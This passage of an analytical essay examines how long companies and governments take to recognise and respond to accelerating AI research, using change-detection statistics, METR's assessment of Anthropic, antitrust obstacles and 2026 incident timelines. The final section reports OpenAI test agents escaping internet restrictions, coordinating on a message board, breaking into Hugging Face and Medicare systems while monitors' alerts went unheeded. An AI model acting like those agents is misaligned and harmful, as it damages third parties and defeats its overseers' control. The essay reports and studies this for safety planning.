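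September 2026 was therefore at most a partial alarm, noticed mainly by people who were already paying attention. It may also have come before the window opened. That timing would help, because people who expect the window to open can recognize it with little or no delay. But if the opening is still years away, many will remember September as a false alarm and be slower to believe the next warning.

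## How long it takes to detect acceleration in the data

If no single event settles whether the window has opened, people have to infer it from data that arrives gradually. AI progress is uneven, so one fast month is weak evidence, and observers who react to it will often raise false alarms. They can wait for several more fast months, but then they lose part of the window. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and their results suggest how long recognition would take even among people who acted on good evidence without the social hesitation that holds real groups back.

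### How evidence builds up

The statistician E. S. Page studied how to detect when a factory machine had gone out of adjustment, since it could keep making bad parts until an inspector noticed. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), he proposed keeping a running total of the evidence. A common form of his method, applied to a monthly indicator of AI progress, has three steps.

1. Score each month's reading. The score is the natural logarithm of how much likelier the reading is if progress has sped up than if it hasn't.
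2. Add the score to the running total. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero, so that years of normal readings don't count against a later change.
3. Raise the alarm when the total passes a bar fixed in advance.

Suppose the readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and a speed-up raises that average by d. A reading x, measured from the old average, gets a score of d·x − d²/2. Before the change the average score is −d²/2, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change it is +d²/2, so the total climbs. This average gain per reading is the information per observation, I.

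If the bar is ln T, false alarms come at least T months apart on average. The delay is then roughly the height of the bar divided by the speed of the climb:

delay ≈ ln T / I.

Gary Lorden showed in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that no method can do much better in the worst case when false alarms must be very rare. For one false alarm in ten years, T is 120 months and the bar is 4.8. A speed-up of one standard deviation adds half a point a month to the total, so the total reaches the bar after about 9.6 months.

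| Size of the speed-up | Average time between false alarms | Delay, simple formula | Delay, closer approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 10 years | 9.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 1 standard deviation | 1 year | 5.0 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 standard deviations | 10 years | 2.4 months | 2.3 months |

The last column uses a correction that David Siegmund published in 1985. The simple formula requires more evidence than necessary, which matters most when the evidence is weak or the observer tolerates frequent false alarms. The corrected delay is (x − 1 + e⁻ˣ)/I, where x solves (eˣ − x − 1)/I = T.

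If the speed-up is one standard deviation and the detector is allowed one false alarm every ten years, then by either calculation the alarm would come after a six-month window had closed. Allowing one false alarm a year roughly halves the delay. Doubling the size of the speed-up helps more, cutting the simple formula's delay to a quarter.

More frequent data would also help. With the quarterly benchmark reports that Cotra wants, detecting the same speed-up would take 22 months by the simple formula and 13 by the more accurate one, if a quarterly reading is no more precise than a monthly one.

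All these figures assume that the change is sudden and that observers know the old average, the usual scatter and the size of the speed-up. With AI, observers have to estimate those three quantities from a few dozen models. The change may also be gradual, in which case the first months contain the least evidence.

### The speed-up of 2024

The best documented case so far comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The group found that the best score rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and about 15 points per year after that. The newest model in the data came out on 17 December 2025, so at least 20 months passed between the change and this finding.

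No acceleration was visible in April 2024. Epoch AI's top score had risen by less than two points since GPT-4 came out 13 months earlier. After that, the new trend rose about seven points a year faster than the old one, which put it about 3.5 points ahead after six months. That gap was about as large as the 90 percent uncertainty range for a single leading model, which is typically three to six points wide in Epoch's later table.

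The same table allows a rough check with the formulas above. From October 2024 to June 2026 the best score rose by an average of 1.2 points a month, but the monthly gains had a standard deviation of 1.6, because many months had no new best model and the score jumped six points in December 2024. Going from 8 to 15 points a year adds 0.58 points a month, which is only 0.37 standard deviations. At one false alarm in ten years, the closer approximation gives a delay of 23 months, while the simple formula, which is poor for weak signals, gives 70. The closer approximation comes out near 20 months partly by luck, since Epoch wasn't running Page's test and the gains don't closely follow a bell curve. But it suggests that careful observers could have taken this long.

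Fitting a bend to noisy data is easy, so Epoch later tested whether the bend was real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. They included a straight line, a line with one bend, and a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a finite date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and for all other models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that had only fitted noise would tend to predict badly.

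Three of the four measures had sped up: the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. On these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

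The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch's later analysis starts the faster trend in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Counting from then shortens the delay to 15 months. The estimated pace before the break is doubtful too, because it relies on early models, and Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023.

It is also unclear how general the speed-up was. The three measures that showed it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses a benchmark called WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

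Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, objects that the speed-up may be temporary, because companies were expanding expensive new methods from a very low starting point. He adds that the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI coding tools made researchers faster. If he is right about the timing, a trigger tied only to faster progress would have correctly detected the speed-up but given a false alarm about the safety window.

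The Epoch case is a fair measure of recognition lag in that the change was large, the data were public and capable people were interested in the answer. But the 20 months include any time when the evidence was sufficient and nobody had yet analyzed it. Some people also suspected a change earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update, notes that METR's original report raised the possibility of faster growth in 2024. That suggestion rested on six data points, and the update later confirmed it. Somebody willing to rely on that evidence could have acted most of a year sooner.

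### When the measurements stop working

Tests give less information as AI gets better at them. In the model Epoch uses to combine mathematics benchmarks, an AI system of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. For a small rise in ability, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the system gets half the questions right and 0.0475 when it gets 95 percent right. By the simple formula, the same improvement takes about five times as long to detect on the second test. At 99 percent it takes 25 times as long.

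Companies have had this problem with the tests meant to warn them about automated research. In November 2025 wunan, a forum user, pointed out that Anthropic had described all of its AI research tests as close to saturation, when they stop registering improvement. Nine months later, as Benzinga (2026) reports, Anthropic said it was less confident in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic knew well in advance that it would need harder tests, but those take time to build.

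METR's time horizon has a similar ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon that doubles every four months would reach 64 hours after eight months, while one that doubles every two months would reach 256. It would be very hard to distinguish these cases with METR's current tasks, yet people would want to know which one they were in at the start of the window. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned again, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

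Outsiders also see the data late, because public scores cover only the models that companies have released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic had put its own speed-up at about 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. When METR added newer internal models, the figure rose to about 1.9. Those models, which the public could not access, made the continuing acceleration much harder to dispute.

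### Measuring the automation of research

AI has to take over research work before it can speed up progress that way, so measuring how much of the work AI does could give an earlier sign of acceleration. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing power instead of staff, and how often AI systems work around their instructions. They could also track whether human review keeps up, since automation can produce more work to review while fewer people understand it.

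Lines of code are the easiest thing to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. It adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post, the company put this share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. Random variation is unlikely to explain a rise this large. The main doubt is about what the index measures, because Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

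Even an accurate share wouldn't measure how fast research is going. If AI finished 26 percent of the work instantly, while the rest took as long as before and couldn't overlap with it, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But AI can also greatly speed up work that people still lead, which the index would miss. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on.

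Asking researchers how much AI helps them is quick but not very reliable. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially well before AI fully automated it. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

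An experiment that compares tasks done with and without AI should be more reliable, but these experiments are becoming harder to run. In METR's February 2026 update on its study of software developers, one participant says it would be painful to be assigned to do a task without AI. Developers kept some tasks out of the study to avoid this. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the experiment would understate the speed-up, and the problem would get worse as developers came to depend on AI. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments in which participants might follow the rules more closely.

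Anthropic used several kinds of evidence for its August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, the company judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than two times plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private version.

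A rule that applies only above a factor of two gives a yes-or-no answer, even though factors of 1.97 and 2 differ little in practice. Near the threshold, even good data can't settle that answer quickly, because separating 1.97 from 2 takes far more evidence than separating 2 from 1.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up research at a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and spending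 on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking the other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

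METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Staff said that AI was mostly assisting human researchers and not yet making important contributions on its own. The pace may therefore have doubled well before the start of Cotra's critical period.

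The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable alternative analyses, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Outsiders can check part of this with Epoch's public scores. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Extending the second period to the release of Claude Opus 5 in late July, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, reduces the ratio to 1.5. The public data therefore point in the same direction, but a few weeks without a new best score change the ratio noticeably. Epoch describes the best public score across all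 companies as rising in a straight line since September 2024, so an observer following only that score would have seen no recent acceleration.

Some of METR's caveats concern what benchmarks can measure. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the gains may be limited to tasks a computer can grade, with less improvement on messier work. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. Its staff also disagreed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

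METR published its estimate 13 months after the start of the period in which it found faster growth. The Epoch case took 20 months for a speed-up of about the same size, but METR's estimate required access that outsiders almost never get. Anthropic had also arranged the work in advance. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Without that preparation, the delay would probably have been longer.

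METR also reviewed the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration under way. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

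Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to verify. He defended it by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was worried about. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version.

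## Why agreement and mobilization take time after recognition

Even if METR's estimate had convinced every leading AI company and the US government that the window was open, they would still have had to agree on a response and then find the people, computing power and legal authority to carry it out. Premise 2 is that these steps take additional time, which could be true even if nobody involved were stubborn or slow.

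### Why companies wait for each other

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would only change which developer is in front, and that everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. So even a company that cared only about safety might keep going.

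How sure a company has to be of its rivals depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a company with one rival values a joint slowdown at 10, a race at 0, racing while the rival slows down at 6, and slowing down while the rival races at −10. It then does better by slowing down only if it thinks the rival is more than 71 percent likely to do the same. If it instead has four rivals that choose independently, and the slowdown works only if all four join, it has to be about 92 percent sure of each one.

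These values are invented, but they show how companies that all prefer a joint slowdown can still wait for each other. If racing against a slower rival were worth 12 instead of 6, a company would do better by racing whatever its rival did. That would be a true prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' situation. Reassurance wouldn't help then, and the agreement would need penalties or outside enforcement.

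Felstead cites a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. However, many people at those companies may not have thought the danger was close, so the letter is weak evidence about what happens after people recognize a danger.

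Companies also doubt each other's evidence, since a rival might exaggerate the danger to slow everyone else down. An agreement therefore has to specify what starts and ends the pause, who judges this, and how each company can check that the others have stopped. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) says that the danger thresholds companies publish differ considerably, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one. Two companies that accept that the window is open could still spend months negotiating these details.

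### Competition law and missing authority

The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without considering the justification. Felstead thinks a joint pause risks falling into that category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

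The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it makes no agreement, but companies have less reason to do this than to pause together. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and orders pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact but could still look like coordination. A formal pact carries the most risk, and the terms that would make it work, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help prove in court that the agreement existed.

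Public statements can also create legal risk. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Companies need such statements to create common knowledge, but their lawyers now have a reason to advise against them.

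According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet companies with concerns. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the official guidance that Mondaq treats as a model covers technical information about cyber threats, and it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can probably share warnings quickly, but they could wait a long time for legal advice before agreeing to slow down. Even a company that expected to win in court might not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

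A law that required every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove this problem, because developers that stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring. But the legislature would need time to pass it. Anthropic acknowledges that no institution has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI holds that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

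It is often unclear who within a government would decide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws, when the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders in Congress were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. All of these people could accept that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whose job it is to act.

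### How delay grows with the number of consents

When a response needs everyone's consent, it has to wait for the slowest party. Suppose n parties consider a proposal at the same time, and each takes m months on average to consent, independently and with exponentially distributed times. The average wait for the last consent is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

With an exponential distribution, a party that hasn't consented yet is as likely to do so in the coming week as it was in the first. If m is two months and five parties are still deciding, the first consent takes 0.4 months on average, because any of the five could consent first. The next three take a further 0.5, 0.7 and 1 month respectively, and the last takes 2 more.

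| Consents needed | Average wait if all decide at once (months) | Average wait if they decide in turn (months) | Chance of waiting over six months if all decide at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 6 | 14% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 10 | 23% |

When all parties decide at the same time, each additional party adds less delay than the one before. Companies that wait to see what their rivals do are closer to deciding one after another, in which case each party adds another two months. The delay can also be shorter if the first consent persuades the others to follow quickly.

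Waiting for the last of the five parties takes up almost half of the total time. If any four of the five were enough, the average wait would fall from 4.6 months to 2.6, and if any three were enough, to 1.6. A lower threshold helps only if the response works without the holdouts, and a slowdown that left out the leading company might not work.

Nobody has measured how long such consents take, so the two months is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that every party eventually consents. If each had a 10 percent chance of refusing for good, all five would consent only 59 percent of the time. In the other 41 percent of cases, the agreement lag would never end.

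### What has to move after the decision

Open Philanthropy's funding decisions go through layers of approval one after another, so the delays add up. Fear of a false start would probably slow each layer further. Cotra says in her 80,000 Hours interview that she doesn't know what process would replace these layers for a billion-dollar decision.

Cotra's experience suggests that funders can move quickly. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, though she had never made one before. But FTX's foundation had already promised money to many of the people affected, so the projects existed and only needed a new funder. During the critical period, someone would also have to design the projects, and on a much larger scale. Cotra later ran a program that made $25 million in grants for tests of AI agents, and a billion dollars is 40 times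 as much.

More than 80 percent of the organization's grant money now pays people's salaries. Cotra expects much of it to pay for AI labor instead once AI systems can do the work better than most of the people the organization funds. The organization would then compete for computing power with AI companies that could use the same chips to train their next models, and the price might become too high. She suggests buying chips early and renting them out until they are needed, or holding investments that rise in value with the price of computing power.

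Owning chips doesn't give a funder access to the newest models, and a company far ahead of its rivals might refuse to sell that access. Cotra guesses that the leading companies will be within about a month of each other when the critical period begins, and that competition will force them to sell access. She is much less sure what happens later, because accelerating progress could widen the gaps between them.

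The AI companies already have the chips and the models, so they would mainly need to reassign them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include AI labor in their safety plans, but at the time of the interview none had said what fraction of it would go to safety instead of further AI development. Cotra thinks the plan is more likely to fail because companies assign too little AI labor to safety than because the technical problem proves too hard. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety. If its managers had not agreed on a share beforehand, they would have to argue about it while competitors pressed ahead. Cotra would prefer companies to raise the share steadily so that they don't need to make a sudden jump.

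People remain a constraint even when AI labor is plentiful, because somebody has to choose projects and check AI work that can't yet be trusted. Governments would need specialists too. Cotra points out that a law reserving half of a company's computing power for safety would require inspectors who could tell safety research from other research, and she doubts that regulators have enough of them.

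### What governments would need

A government might have to recruit those specialists and obtain the legal power to send them in while AI kept changing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures falling behind rapidly changing AI capabilities. Unlike the total lag L, which measures the delay before the first response, adaptation lag can return with every new generation of models, even after a successful start.

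Developers may be unable to test and introduce safeguards as fast as new dangers appear, and officials may learn of the dangers too late. When the paper came out in 2025, the US and British AI safety institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing of internal models and prompt disclosure of catastrophic risks to governments. They add that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Disclosure alone would help officials recognize dangers sooner, but if they lacked the power to act, they would still have to wait for new laws.

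The paper also states that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. This figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the time surely varies between practices, but protecting AI software from the most capable attackers could plausibly take years. A company that began a two-year project at the start of an 18-month window would finish six months after the window closed. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat the automation of AI research as a deadline for having safeguards ready.

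Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out which capacities a government could improvise. They listed 65, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. They rated 13 of these against just under 30 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each pairing, the raters asked whether the capacity was needed, whether a competent government could field it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it.

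They judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, including the means to verify what developers are doing and to contain dangerous systems. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 36 percent for cyberattacks, which existing institutions could do more to handle.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capacities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each one ready, independently, it would have only a 28 percent chance of having all 12 ready. If preparing each capacity took two months on average and all the work began together, the last would be ready after 6.2 months, by the same formula used for consents.

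The research team made these pilot ratings itself, rated each capacity at most twice, and cautions against relying on the exact results. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, which not every country has. The idea that one missing part can make a response fail is more convincing than any of the percentages. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance.

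### Which delays can overlap

Adding up the time that every task takes would overstate L, because some preparation can begin before anyone has agreed on a response. Let R be the recognition lag and A the agreement lag. Let P be the preparation that can run alongside the negotiations, and F the final work that has to wait for a decision. If preparation starts at recognition, then

L = R + max(A, P) + F.

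Suppose recognition takes one month, agreement three, preparation three and the final work one. Done one after another, these steps take eight months, longer than a six-month window. If preparation runs alongside agreement, they take five, which leaves one usable month. The mobilization lag, measured from the decision, falls from four months to one.

Starting preparation even earlier wouldn't shorten L in this example, because the negotiations would still take three months. If preparation took 12 months, L would be 14 months, and faster negotiations wouldn't shorten it.

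| What must move | What can start before agreement | What has to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Hiring and training | Inspecting a company's internal work, until it consents or the law requires it |
| Computing power | Buying or reserving chips | Taking chips away from AI development, until the company decides to |
| Money | Designing projects and a faster approval process | Spending the bulk of the fund |
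| Legal powers | Drafting laws and emergency orders | Using the powers, until a legislature grants them |
| Newest models | Negotiating terms of access | Using the models, until the developer grants access |

Early preparation costs money that may be wasted if no agreement follows. Chips are a cheap precaution if they can be rented out in the meantime, but it is harder to justify keeping trained inspectors before there is anything to inspect.

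In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose overlap on a much larger scale. The world would build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before anyone agrees to use it. They think people who disagree about whether a halt is needed should still want to be able to order one. That seems reasonable, but governments would first have to agree to build the switch and to let others monitor their chips. Some of the agreement lag would therefore come earlier, when there may be more time.

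Mengesha and colleagues also found that a government could begin mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries before settling its strategy, because both ranked near the top under almost every rule they compared for choosing priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capacities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems met it in 32 percent. But containment is much harder to start without agreement, because it can mean shutting down systems that companies and their customers depend on.

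## How long noticing and responding took in 2026

Dated records from several AI incidents in 2026 show how long companies and governments took to notice a problem and respond. In each incident, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) accessed computers without permission or got around limits on their internet access. None of these incidents marked the start of the critical period, but many of the same people would have to respond when it does start, so it is useful to know how fast they were.

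### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of events. The first action Hugging Face could recover took place at 02:28 UTC on July 9, and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after its security team had cut the agents' access. The agents entered the company's production systems, which run its public service, on July 11. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of those inside Hugging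 Face.

The date Hugging Face noticed is less clear. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday, July 11. Both dates could be right if the first alerts came on Saturday and the company recognized the attack on Monday. According to noze, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

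The company also lost some time finding a suitable AI model, a small mobilization lag that preparation could have prevented. It wanted to use AI to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the log contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It now advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one.

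When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its research systems, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because its attacker had taken them. OpenAI concluded from this that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

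OpenAI took 11 days from the first recovered action to recognize what had happened, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. But the tests were still running, and on July 19, the day of the alert, agents gained far-reaching access to OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to notice. On about May 26, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken control of a service that supplied them with software. The staff took the service offline, fixed what they had found and let the tests resume on July 7, a day before the agents got online again. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible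 for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the messages were. It accepts that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

The June 27 alert came 23 days before OpenAI recognized the break-in, so the delay had more to do with understanding the evidence than with collecting it. Understanding it was harder than it looks in hindsight. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. We can't tell how unreasonable it was to dismiss this alert without knowing how many similar ones turned out to be harmless.

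OpenAI took longer to shut down the model that did most of the damage than to stop the tests. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version. Even with full authority over its own computers, OpenAI needed nine days after its discovery to finish the shutdown.

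OpenAI announced a broader response on August 18. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the company had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until August 28. The announcement came 29 days after OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. The decision to pause took at most that long, because the pause could have begun before the announcement.

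### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI dates the start to July 8, when the agents reached the internet, while Hugging Face dates it to July 9, when the first action it could recover took place. Their accounts also differ by about four and a half hours on when the agents first ran commands on an outside computer. Neither difference changes the delays much.

Accounts differ more on when the companies first made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI's later report gives July 17, and Satter and colleagues give "on or around July 20". The first two dates probably refer to the customer inquiry and the third to the first conversation about a shared incident.

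Satter and colleagues also report that OpenAI staff saw clues in their logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, which fits OpenAI's account of an alert on the 19th and a confirmed link on the 20th. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted in late July that OpenAI still hadn't said when it realized its models were responsible. According to Willison, OpenAI gave the date in its talk on August 5, so outsiders had to wait 16 days after the link was confirmed to learn from OpenAI how long recognition had taken.

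Independent investigators checked only part of the companies' account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They agree with the companies that agents found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and first got data out of its servers early on July 11, though they had to reconstruct the times.

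*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) mostly covers July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI chose. OpenAI's own investigation was outside the investigators' remit, and they didn't see its report before publication. The evidence for the July 19 alert is therefore mainly OpenAI's own account. The July 20 date for the companies' first contact is better supported, because Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf gave reporters about the same date.

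### The Australian Medicare portal

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its agents' earlier activity and found that one of them, while researching medical spending, had got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

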